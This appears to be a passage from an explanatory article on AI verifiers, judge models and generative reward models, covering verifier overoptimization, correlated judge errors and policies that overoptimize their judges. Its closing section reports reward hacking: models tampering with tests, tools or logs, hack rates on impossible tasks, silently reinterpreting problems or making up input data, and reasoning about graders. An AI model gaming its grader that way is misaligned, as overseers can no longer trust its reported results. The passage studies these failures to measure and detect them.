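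Choosing the solution that the verifier ranked highest worked better as the number of solutions grew to 400, but worse beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that larger batches contained more solutions that the verifier overrated. Biased human judges can't explain the decline, because the labels came from an automatic comparison. The labels did count some badly reasoned solutions as right because they happened to reach the correct answer. But the main difference from a pass-or-fail checker is that the verifier gave each solution its own score, so selection could again favor the solutions that the verifier overrated most.

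Developers can also ask a language model whether an answer is right. Iyengar analyzed verdicts from eight AI judges on answers that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of the right answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. Its acceptance therefore multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only about 1.8.

Asking more judges didn't help on these problems. A majority vote over nine verdicts raised the acceptance of right answers to 95.5%, but it also raised the acceptance of wrong ones to 53.4%. The judges tended to make the same mistakes, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Iyengar proves that extra votes lower the accuracy ceiling for a problem exactly when they increase the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level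 science questions, the judges' mistakes varied more. Nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised final accuracy with 64 samples by 4.8 points.

A judge can also go through the right steps and still reach the wrong verdict. In one altered GSM8K problem from *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026), Sara earns nothing for the first four times she mows a lawn. The AI judge quoted this condition word for word, then approved a solution that counted pay for every mowing.

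### Judges that reason before a verdict

A generative reward model is a language model that reads two responses and writes which is better, instead of giving each a score. It can name the winner directly or write out its reasoning first. Reasoning should make the verdicts more accurate. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tests whether reasoning also makes the reward model better at training a policy.

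They chose creative writing, where no program can check which story is better. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes in each pair as the preferred one. This reference judge matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it as the measure of true quality, like the gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and trained smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on its verdicts on other pairs of Reddit stories.

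The direct judges learned through SFT on the correct verdicts, and the reasoning judges through GRPO with a reward for reaching the correct verdict. At every size, the reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge more often than the direct judge did on a fixed set of story pairs.

Raychev and colleagues then used the judges to train policies with online DPO. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for a prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders. If the two verdicts canceled out, the program dropped the pair. The reference judge regularly compared stories from different stages of training, and the researchers turned its verdicts into Elo ratings. Elo is the Bradley–Terry model on the scale used in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

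When the policy and the judge each had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the direct judge peaked at a reference rating of 961, and the one trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803. With that gap, the first policy would win about 71% of comparisons against the second. The second policy's reference rating then fell to 501 by the end of training, while its rating from its own judge continued to rise, from 1,808 to 1,971. Individual ratings are noisy, since the reference rating was 577 only ten steps before the end, but the decline from 803 is much larger than that 76-point difference.

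The next table shows, for each of the eight combinations of policy and judge size, how far the peak rating with a direct judge exceeded the peak with a reasoning judge. These ratings come from a separate fit, so the gap for the 4-billion-parameter pair differs slightly from the one above.

| Policy size | Judge size | Direct judge's lead, in Elo points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
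| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The direct judge did better in seven of the eight settings, and the interval excludes zero in five. But the intervals reflect only variation from the choice of comparisons, not from retraining the policies.

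Even among the reasoning judges, more accurate judges didn't always train better policies. A 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the reference judge on 79.2% of pairs after 250 steps of GRPO and on 82.3% after 300 steps, but the 250-step version trained a better policy. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs was also a poor guide to training results for reward models that output a single number.

Raychev and colleagues suggest that the reasoning judges may have learned arguments that work for human stories but not for the policy's increasingly unusual ones. GRPO rewarded the judges only for their verdicts, not for sound reasoning. But the experiment can't show that reasoning itself was the cause, because the two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods.

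The choice of reference judge is a bigger concern. It belonged to the same model family as the others and gave its verdicts without reasoning, so it may share biases with the direct judges. When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the direct judge's best policy began with the same line. A human reader would soon tire of this, but a judge that compares only two stories at a time can easily miss it.

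Raychev and colleagues ran a small follow-up in which a different judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compared the best 4-billion-parameter policies from two settings. The policy trained with the direct judge won 17 of 40 comparisons when the training judges had 4 billion parameters and 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion. The combined win rate was 52.5%, with an interval from about 42% to 63%, so the follow-up doesn't establish which kind of judge is better. But the reference ratings imply win rates of about 68% and 82% in these settings, and the new judge's results give little support to an advantage that large. Some of that advantage may come from policies that learned to produce answers the reference judge rates highly.

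Training with larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. This result also depends on the reference judge, so it has the same limitation.

### Gaming by current models

Models that write and run code can sometimes change how a program grades their work, as well as the work itself. Wang and colleagues distinguish between exploiting a judge's blind spots or a rubric's gaps and tampering with the tests, tools or logs that produce the grade. They argue that models move toward tampering as they become more capable.

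Developers can measure this behavior by giving a model a task that has no honest solution. This sets s to zero in the false-positive formula, so any apparent success must come from getting around the task. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports results on impossible coding problems and impossible tasks in a graphical interface. The table shows how often the model hacked the task, with and without an instruction not to.

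| Task | Instruction not to hack | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Yes | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Computer use | No | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Computer use | Yes | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Claude Mythos Preview, the newer model, hacked less often in every condition, so gaming doesn't have to become more common as models improve. But it still hacked one in five coding problems when told not to. These rates don't show how often it games ordinary tasks, where it can succeed honestly. The summary also lists behaviors that a checker that sees only final results could miss, such as reinterpreting a problem without saying so or making up input data.

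Another approach is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. This reasoning can show that the model is paying attention to the grader even when its final answer looks normal. But a model can think about its grader and still do the task properly, and it can game a test without writing about it. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a caution that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.
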